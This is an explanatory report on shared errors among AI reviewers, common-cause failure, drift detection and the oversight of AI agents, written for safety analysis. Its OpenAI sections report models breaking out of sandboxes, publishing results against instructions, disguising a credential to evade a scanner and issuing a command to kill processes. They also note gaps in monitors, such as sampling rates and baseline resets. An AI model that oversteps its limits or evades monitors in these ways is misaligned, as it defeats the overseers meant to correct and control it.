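In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues for using AI as a second check when the first is imperfect. AI models had been judged unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards in a laboratory safety test. Radpour replies that such a model can still be valuable alongside a person. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, together they miss only 6%.

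The 6% comes from multiplying the researcher's 20% miss rate by the AI's 30%. That is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that the AI is as likely to miss a hazard the researcher caught as one the researcher missed. Given only the two miss rates, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0%, if their misses never overlap, to 20%, if the AI misses everything the researcher misses and so adds nothing. Radpour says that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors, and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but the projected figures assume no correlation.

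### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several safeguards at once. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β (beta) of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all the safeguards together, and the rest occur independently.

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of hazards. If they are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of hazards get past both. If instead a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, so that β is 20%, each check misses 4% of hazards independently and both miss the same further 1%. About 0.04² + 0.01 = 1.16% of hazards then get past both, more than four times as many. Shared misses account for 1 percentage point of that, so reducing the independent misses would achieve little.

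Field data suggest that engineers have tended to set β too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11–20% for equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had used 5–7%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given equipment group while others had many, so a value measured at one site may not hold at another.

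Drift can raise β without changing how well either check works on its own. Suppose a hospital uses two AI reviewers to look for dangerous drug orders and simplifies the arrangement over a year. The β values in this example are invented.

| Arrangement | β | Each reviewer misses | Both miss, per 10,000 dangerous orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, drug databases and instructions | 0% | 5% | 25 |
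| One drug database for both | 20% | 5% | 116 |
| The same instructions as well | 40% | 5% | 209 |
| The same model as well | 80% | 5% | 401 |

Each change has a good reason, such as avoiding conflicting alerts or saving money. A manager who tests each reviewer separately after every change will find the same 5% miss rate, while the number of dangerous orders that get past both rises sixteenfold. To detect this rise, the hospital would have to give both reviewers the same dangerous orders and count how many both miss.

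### Where AI checks get their dependence

The most obvious shared cause is using one model both to do the work and to review it. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a single model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Whether the same model reviewed in a fresh session or in the original conversation made no clear difference.

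The result favours using a second model, but two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a better reviewer. A lightweight outside model scored no higher than the model reviewing its own work.

Using another model from the same supplier to check a model's work may not reduce self-preference much. In *CSWBench* (2026), a study of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as both a writer and an evaluator. Compared with human ratings, it overrated its own writing and its sibling models' writing by about the same amount, relative to writing from other companies' models. Creative writing is very different from drug orders, but a similar bias could remain if a company used a sibling model to avoid self-preference.

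Different models can also share data. If both of the hospital's reviewers read a child's weight from the same wrong record, both may pass an adult dose, however different the models are. Both may also miss an error if they work from a summary that has left out a rule. Rewording the instructions is unlikely to make up for missing information, and it may do little to reduce other shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to choose the better of two answers, using two styles of prompt. On their main test set, models prompted in different styles shared errors just as much as models prompted in the same style.

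Shared suppliers create a third kind of dependence. Two models from different companies may run on the same cloud service and stop together when it fails. Such an outage is usually easier to notice than a shared error because the models return no answer, but it becomes dangerous if the software treats no answer as approval.

A supplier can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. If two AI reviewers call the model by that name, both change at the same time, and so does any monitor built on it. Customers have a chance to retest their monitors only if the supplier announces the change. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often such changes weaken several checks at once, partly because gathering it would require customers to record which version answered each request.

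### Evidence that different models make the same errors

Using different companies' models would solve much of the problem if their errors were unrelated. Several studies have tested whether they are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 1,000 pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of answers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 programs from one specification for a missile-defence calculation, then ran each program on a million inputs.

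| Study | What the researchers counted | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer, when two models were both wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Kohli | Items that all nine models got wrong | Fewer than 1 | 51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Two leading models wrong on the same pair | About 0.6% | About 5% |
| Ron and colleagues | Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 115 | 429 |

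The percentages for Hossain and colleagues are a rough conversion of their finding that the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each model was wrong about 8% of the time, so with independent errors both would be wrong 0.08² = 0.64% of the time, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. In the beta-factor model, a joint error rate of 5% corresponds to a β of about 60%, far above the values for valves and gas detectors. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a second leading model would remove only about 40% of the first one's errors, whereas an independent one would remove 92%.

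Kohli uses another measure, the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

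More capable models seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the three leading models, against about 0.2 among five small downloadable models. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among several models from Google. A leading model and a small one shared far fewer errors (a correlation of 0.07), so a weaker model can add more independent information than another strong one. But adding weaker models doesn't always improve the decision. On the same 400 pairs, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote that mixed six leading models with five small ones.

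These studies don't establish that shared training causes all the shared errors. The 33% in the table was calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written question. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagreed on many of the items, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. The cause matters less to someone relying on the checks, because difficult cases that both reviewers miss will get through either way.

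Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to a specific mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The same mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents. A few other failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification, which no reviewer working from the same document could be sure of resolving.

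Shared errors also affect the choice of voting rule. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. For a safety check, an organisation could instead stop an action if any reviewer objects, which would catch more hazards but also mean dealing with every reviewer's false alarms.

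### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a fault in the software that maintained network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. This was not an AI failure, but it is a useful case because automated systems that AWS had made redundant failed together through connections that were hard to see in advance.

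One program produced plans for directing traffic to the database, and three copies of a second program, running independently in separate locations, applied them. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October one copy was unusually slow. By the time it updated the database's main address, its check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting plans that were many generations old, including the one now in use. That deletion left the address record empty and stopped every copy from making further updates. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

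Both copies had followed their instructions. The slow one had passed its check, and the other had correctly identified the plan as old. Running three copies protected AWS against the loss of one location, but it also made this failure possible because all three could change the same record.

Restoring the record took a little over two and a half hours, but other services stayed down for much longer:

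- The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them while the database was down. When it tried to recover them all at once, it became overloaded, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it.
- New servers then came into service before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks failed on some equipment that was working and removed it from use. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.
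- Some customers could not sign in, because the sign-in system also depended on the database.
- The customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that it consulted about accounts began sending invalid answers. The site could bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if it responded wrongly, so it blocked legitimate users.

The support site's problem could easily recur in AI-assisted work. An organisation may have a backup for when a model is unavailable but none for when the model is confidently wrong. AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across servers) can remove after failed health checks, which is a baseline check on the total removed.

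AI agents could make such a failure harder to handle. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) predicts that some companies will let agents respond to outages before calling a person. He worries that agents will meet a problem they can't solve, make it worse, and leave people to work out what both the original system and the agents have done. Even without agents making changes, AWS engineers took almost two hours after restoring the database to begin the restarts that brought the server system back.

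### What dependence does to causal analysis

The test of removing one link from an accident chain, which worked badly for the braking delay in Tempe, can fail when more than one cause was sufficient. Suppose a doctor orders an adult dose for a child, and an AI reviewer passes it. The child's record shows the wrong weight, and a recent update has also made the reviewer stop comparing doses with weights. Correcting only the weight wouldn't stop the order, because the reviewer still wouldn't compare it with the dose. Nor would reversing only the update, because the reviewer would compare the dose with the wrong weight and find nothing unusual. The test would therefore rule out both causes, although the hospital has to fix both.

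The investigator therefore has to test causes in combination. Ten possible causes give 1,024 combinations, so someone has to decide which are worth testing.

A rerun may not settle the question either, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the reviewer wrongly passes such an order 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten reruns will all be correct. The investigator would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. These calculations assume the same version is still available. If the supplier has replaced it, a rerun tests a different model.

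Even a controlled experiment can lose this information, and a hospital that never expected an investigation will probably have kept less. Song recorded the model requested for each review but not the version the supplier used. The records of the same-model reviews contained no raw output. Song left out one run of 30 reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited work.

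The surviving records may also belong to several organisations. The hospital knows who approved the order, the software vendor has the instructions and retrieved documents, the model's supplier knows which version was used, and the cloud company knows what failed in the infrastructure. AWS promises to publish a summary of any event with broad and significant customer impact and to keep it available for at least five years, but a customer harmed by a smaller fault can't count on a public account.

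In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) call this "distributed causation", because no single party controls every link between a decision and the harm. They warn that a company may use "autonomous behaviour" as a final explanation, which draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions and chose to deploy it. Distributed causation isn't unique to AI. The decisions behind the Zeebrugge ferry disaster were also spread across departments, but those departments belonged to one company, so a court could examine them together.

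### Methods that cope, and the records they need

A fault tree can represent a shared cause if the analyst draws it once and connects it to both checks. The shared cause then forms a cut set by itself, meaning that it alone is enough to defeat both checks. An analyst who draws two separate boxes and multiplies their probabilities will repeat the error behind the 6% figure. CAST is better for finding the shared cause, because the analyst examines what information each controller relied on. An AcciMap can include the suppliers.

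Process tracing follows what each person and automated system did, and how each assessed the situation, from the start of an event to its end, so the analysis doesn't depend on a single "what if". In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the safety researcher David Woods (2025) describes a study by Rayo and colleagues that used this method on eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The study found that one automated system could hide another's misbehaviour and, by compensating for it, put the aircraft in a state that was harder for the crew to recover from. It also found that complex automation could conceal connections that turned planned redundancy into a single point of failure.

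Aviation investigators can do this because aircraft carry flight recorders. AI-assisted operations would need similar records, made as events happen and kept under agreements with suppliers.

| What the investigator needs to know | Record | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Exact version and settings for each request | Model supplier |
| What it had seen | Full instructions, retrieved documents and any summary | Software vendor or operator |
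| What it did | Unedited output and actions, with times | Software vendor or operator |
| What the checks had in common | Dated list of the models, data and services behind each one | Operator, with suppliers' help |
| What the person did | What was on the screen, and any changes before approval | Operator |

The dated list of dependencies is probably the record organisations are least likely to have, because nobody needs it for daily work. Without it, an investigator may find that two checks share a supplier today but be unable to tell whether they shared one on the day of the accident.

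### The case for adding AI checks anyway

Supporters of AI checks can accept all this and still recommend a second one, because the realistic alternative is often no second check. Two checks with a β of 20% miss 1.16% of hazards, which is much worse than the 0.25% that two independent checks would miss but much better than the 5% that one check misses. Even at the β of about 60% implied by the leading models' shared errors, the second check catches a substantial share of the hazards the first one misses. If the first check doesn't get worse and the second can only raise objections, adding the second can't increase the number of missed hazards.

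People and AI may also share fewer errors than two AI models do. Radpour points out that a language model doesn't get tired on a night shift. He also cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support. This measured result is stronger evidence than his projections because it already includes the effect of any errors the doctors and the AI shared. But the studies followed groups of patients over time, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

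Redundant software also gives some protection against failure. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was good at correcting unusual mistakes, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

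The case for adding a second check assumes that the first stays as good as it was. In Radpour's example, a researcher alone misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, so together they would miss 6% if their misses were independent. If the researcher comes to look only at what the AI flags, together they will miss at least 30%, which is worse than the researcher did alone. This could happen without any change in the AI's score. An organisation can guard against it by having the person record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

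What the AI is allowed to do with its conclusions also matters. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026), an audit of AI reviews of research manuscripts, judged current models useful for producing comments under human oversight but unsuitable for scoring or screening. Radpour also has an advisory system in mind and regards its false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which is reasonable if a person reads the alarm and decides what to do. At Amazon, however, the software acted automatically on false alarms from the health checks and took working equipment out of service.

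## Detecting and stopping drift in operation

Safeguards can weaken together without any visible failure, so an organisation has to look for drift while its work still seems normal. Airlines have long done this by using recorded data, trained observers and crew reports to study flights that ended safely.

### What airlines learn from ordinary flights

| Method | What it records | What it tends to miss |
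|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | Speed, height, control positions and many other measurements from each flight | Why the crew acted as they did |
| Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) | An observer's notes on hazards, errors and how the crew handled them | Habits that crews drop when someone is watching |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Accounts by pilots, controllers and others of near misses and mistakes | Anything they regard as normal |

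In flight data monitoring, software compares each flight with fixed limits, such as a maximum rate of descent near the ground. Analysts track how often crews exceed those limits across the fleet. International standards require airlines to monitor their larger aircraft this way, though in the United States it is voluntary.

In 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people aboard, after the crew tried to take off with the flight controls locked. A full check of the controls before take-off would have revealed the problem. Data from the aircraft's recorder showed that the two pilots had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs, but this was discovered only after the crash.

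The NTSB then asked the business aviation industry's trade association to find out how common the habit was. Data from about 144,000 flights showed that crews had made only a partial check, or none, before roughly 18% of them. Accident investigations can't supply this figure because it comes from flights that ended safely. It also suggests that skipping the check rarely causes an accident by itself, since someone must also have left the lock on.

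There is less evidence that monitoring reduces accidents, partly because airlines that adopted it were also improving training and equipment. Airlines can also detect a problem without correcting it. They generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, reported that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches, although many airlines had the data to see this.

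In a LOSA, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and takes confidential notes, which the airline promises not to use for discipline. Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, changed its training, and repeated the audit in 2000. Unstable approaches fell by well over half. There was no comparison airline. Crews probably fly more carefully with an observer behind them, but that wouldn't explain the fall if the effect was much the same in both years. An observer in the hospital pharmacy could learn whether the pharmacist reads the order, which the approval log doesn't show.

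ASRS grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected reports and removed the names. The regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

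The system's many warnings about specific hazards, such as confusing charts, are good evidence that it finds problems, but it can't measure how common they are. NASA cautions that the number of reports gives only a lower limit on the number of problems, and a rise may mean people have become more willing to report. People also seldom report what they have come to see as normal, so confidential reporting is probably the weakest of the three methods at detecting drift that has already become routine.

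A legal commentary published by Mondaq similarly recommends tracking AI agents' behaviour over time instead of auditing single actions. It gives the example of a cost-cutting agent that gradually defers necessary maintenance because its measured performance improves each time. The commentary also recommends manual checks on a random sample outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't predict which outputs will get extra attention. Like a LOSA, such a sample shows how people and systems behave in normal operation.

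### A running total for small losses

An organisation that takes regular measurements also needs a rule for deciding when a change matters. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures from a fixed reference.

Suppose engineers spend an average of 20 minutes reviewing each change that an AI agent makes to a company's software, and the average then falls by half a minute a week. A rule that flags any weekly fall of more than one minute will never fire. A CUSUM compares each week with the original 20 minutes. It ignores the first minute of any shortfall, adds the rest to a running total, and never lets the total go below zero. If xₜ is the average in week t, the total is

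Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (20 − xₜ) − 1)

The company sets the alarm at 8.

| Week | Average review, minutes | Fall since last week | Shortfall from 20, less 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
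| 8 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |

The alarm sounds in week eight, when reviews still take 16 minutes. A floor of 15 minutes would have caught this decline a few weeks later. But if reviews had fallen to 18 minutes and stayed there, the floor would never have triggered an alarm, while the CUSUM would have gained one point a week and passed 8 in the ninth week. A fall to 19 minutes would never set off either alarm, because the company has decided to tolerate a one-minute drop.

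### False alarms and resets

Suppose the true average stays at 20 minutes, but weekly averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The rule about weekly falls then gives too many false alarms, firing in about 36% of weeks when nothing has changed. With the half-minute drift added, it fires in about 43%, so an alarm is almost no evidence of drift. The CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years.

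That figure is sensitive to the variation. If the standard deviation is 4 minutes, false alarms come about every four months. A company with fifty teams, each with the steadier pattern, would get about eight false alarms a year. It can raise the alarm level, but it will then detect real drift later. Before choosing the level, it should measure the normal variation for a while, preferably when no one has yet begun to rely on the AI.

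Anyone who can reset the reference can also keep the alarm from sounding, without appearing to. If a manager resets the reference to the latest average every seven weeks and clears the running total, the total will peak at 7.5 and the alarm will never sound, even though reviews will be down to 6 minutes after 28 weeks. The manager could plausibly justify each reset by saying, for example, that the reviewers have got faster.

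Sometimes that justification is true. The agent may be making smaller changes, or a better tool may save reviewers time. A company can test this by planting known faults and checking whether reviewers still find as many as before. The person who approves a reset should not be responsible for how quickly the team works, or they will have the same conflict of interest that Mulloy had over the booster launch constraint. The company should keep the original reference on the chart after a reset so later readers can see how far the work has moved in total.

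Review time measures attention only indirectly. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else. Planted faults also guard against this problem. Missing data is another risk. Mishra and Sharad note that attaching an identifier to an agent's actions isn't enough to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose record is missing. Similarly, if a drift chart shows a week with no data as a normal week, readers can't tell the two apart.

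### Corrective measures and their costs

An alarm is useful only if someone can restore the margin, and every way of doing so has a cost.

Expiry dates on exceptions keep temporary permissions from becoming permanent by default. A team that grants four exceptions a month will have 48 open after a year if none of them ends. If each lasts three months, about 12 will be open at any time. Renewing them takes work, however, and one could lapse in the middle of an emergency. Expiry is also weak protection if renewal is automatic. Mulloy's waivers were in effect expiring exceptions because each covered a single flight, but he kept granting them. Limiting renewals would help, as would sending the second request to someone other than the person who approved the first.

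A limit on total change works like the airlines' threshold for reweighing an aircraft. Where changes can't be added up, an organisation could limit the number of open exceptions, or the share of software tests that an agent may write before people review the whole set. The limit will sometimes delay a useful change because of earlier harmless ones. People will also be tempted to describe changes as too small to count, so the organisation still needs an occasional full measurement.

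Properly reapproving a model after an upgrade can take a lot of work. Suppose an AI reviewer used to catch 95% of dangerous drug orders and the new version catches 90%, so it misses twice as many. A hospital would need to test each version on about 430 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, though it could need fewer if it ran the same errors through both versions. If upgrades arrive every two months and approval takes two weeks, the hospital will be running an outdated model nearly a quarter of the time, perhaps with security faults that the upgrade would have fixed. A short test for minor updates and a full one for major updates is a reasonable compromise, provided that a series of minor updates eventually triggers the full test.

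Practice without the AI preserves the skills that people need to check it or take over from it. Airlines use simulators for this, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. In medicine, if the AI helps doctors find growths, patients seen on practice days without it get worse care. Practicing on recorded cases with known answers avoids this, but it takes staff away from patients and may not reproduce the pressure of a real clinic.

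The last measure is to name a person who can reduce a system's authority, a role that Carlucci and colleagues found missing. That person needs a less drastic option than switching the system off, such as having it prepare work for approval instead of acting alone. They also need staff who can take over the work. Stopping an AI that prepares 400 orders a month is safe only if the pharmacists can prepare them by hand, and they may no longer be able to if they have stopped practising. Some stops will prove unnecessary, and if managers punish people for these, staff will be less willing to stop the system when it is necessary.

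### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

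In a second case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI presents this as an example of drift that checks on single actions miss. The example is imperfect because the model wrote openly that it was trying to get around the scanner. A check on that single action could have caught the evasion if it included the model's comments.

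OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user reviews it. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, which fits Ying and colleagues' finding that agents break rules they can no longer see. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low-severity.

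OpenAI gives no numbers, and one of the missed actions makes the severity rating questionable. The model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using, which timed out before doing any damage. The rating may be fair, since only one machine was at risk. But if the action was rated minor because nothing happened, that is the same reasoning that led NASA to accept damaged O-rings. OpenAI also says it has been tuning the monitor to interrupt people less "without weakening the safeguards". It would have to test each new version on the same set of failures to know whether that is true.

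OpenAI's second document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

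*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training in detail. A team member who did not write the safety case prepares a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders responsible for research, safety and science then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

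The automatic pause and individual vetoes protect well against a group that talks itself into continuing. They work less well against gradual change, because no single discovery triggers the pause. To catch gradual change, reviewers would have to compare each new safety case with the first one as well as the previous one. The guidelines are also narrow. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a company's everyday use of its own coding agents.

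### Newer statements

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage as it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. It also says that the company monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

The monitoring has four layers, which OpenAI described on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer checks the model's internal activity for warning patterns, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms there so that it misses less. This layer also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. A kind of misbehaviour that the first layer cannot detect would have to occur about 59 times for the sample to have a 95% chance of including it. Internal coding work and the training of the most capable models skip the first layer and go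 straight to an AI reviewer.

That reviewer examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. A second AI system investigates the agent's full history only if the reviewer finds something suspicious, so a slow change might go unnoticed unless its latest part looks wrong. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that the reviewer works from the same context the agent had when it acted, so it may lack any rule that a summary dropped. However, OpenAI runs a check each time an agent summarises its earlier work, which is a sensible time to look for a lost rule.

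OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitors after the same incident it tested them on. The original failure was also partly a lack of coverage, since these monitors weren't active during the tests in which the attack began. A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

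OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, for stopping agents. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every agentic task needs an approved safety justification, and that the system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models until it recovers, which avoids the danger of software treating no answer as approval. At the time of the report, this blocking applied to research on the most capable models, with the rest to follow. But detection may take 15 minutes before those 35 seconds begin, which is too slow for an action like the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds, so the system is better suited to drift that takes hours.

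OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which reverses the burden that Barkett and colleagues think competition creates. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

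Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. Changing the limits this way has the same weakness as the baseline that reviewers reset, unless someone outside the companies decides when the confidence is justified.

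### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything above is OpenAI's own account, even where a newspaper reports it. Outside checks have begun but cover much less. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings neither confirm nor refute the later claims.

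On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's four research questions are about whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. An assessor looking for organisational drift would also need to track alarm thresholds, exceptions and pauses over several years.

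### Reporting duties in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

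Neither article will have much practical effect for some time. Both cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the duties for those systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act leaves most aircraft systems to aviation law. General-purpose models come under separate provisions, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its processes for those cover internal use in only some cases.

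Incident reports are a poor way to detect gradual change because serious incidents are so rare that a regulator would need many years of reports to see a difference. In the pharmacy example, missed errors rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 a month over a year. If 1 missed error in 100 causes serious harm, the hospital would expect a reportable incident about once every fourteen years at the first rate and about once every four years at the second.

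Article 72 is better suited to the task, but it may lead providers to monitor the wrong thing. It requires the provider to monitor how its AI system performs. In the pharmacy, the system's performance stayed the same while the pharmacist's checking changed, and only the hospital could see that change.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices offers a closer model. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers must measure the increase against a baseline rate they set in advance in the device's technical documents. A similar rule for AI could cover overridden warnings, planted errors that people miss, and the time people spend on reviews. Hospitals and other users would have to supply much of that data.
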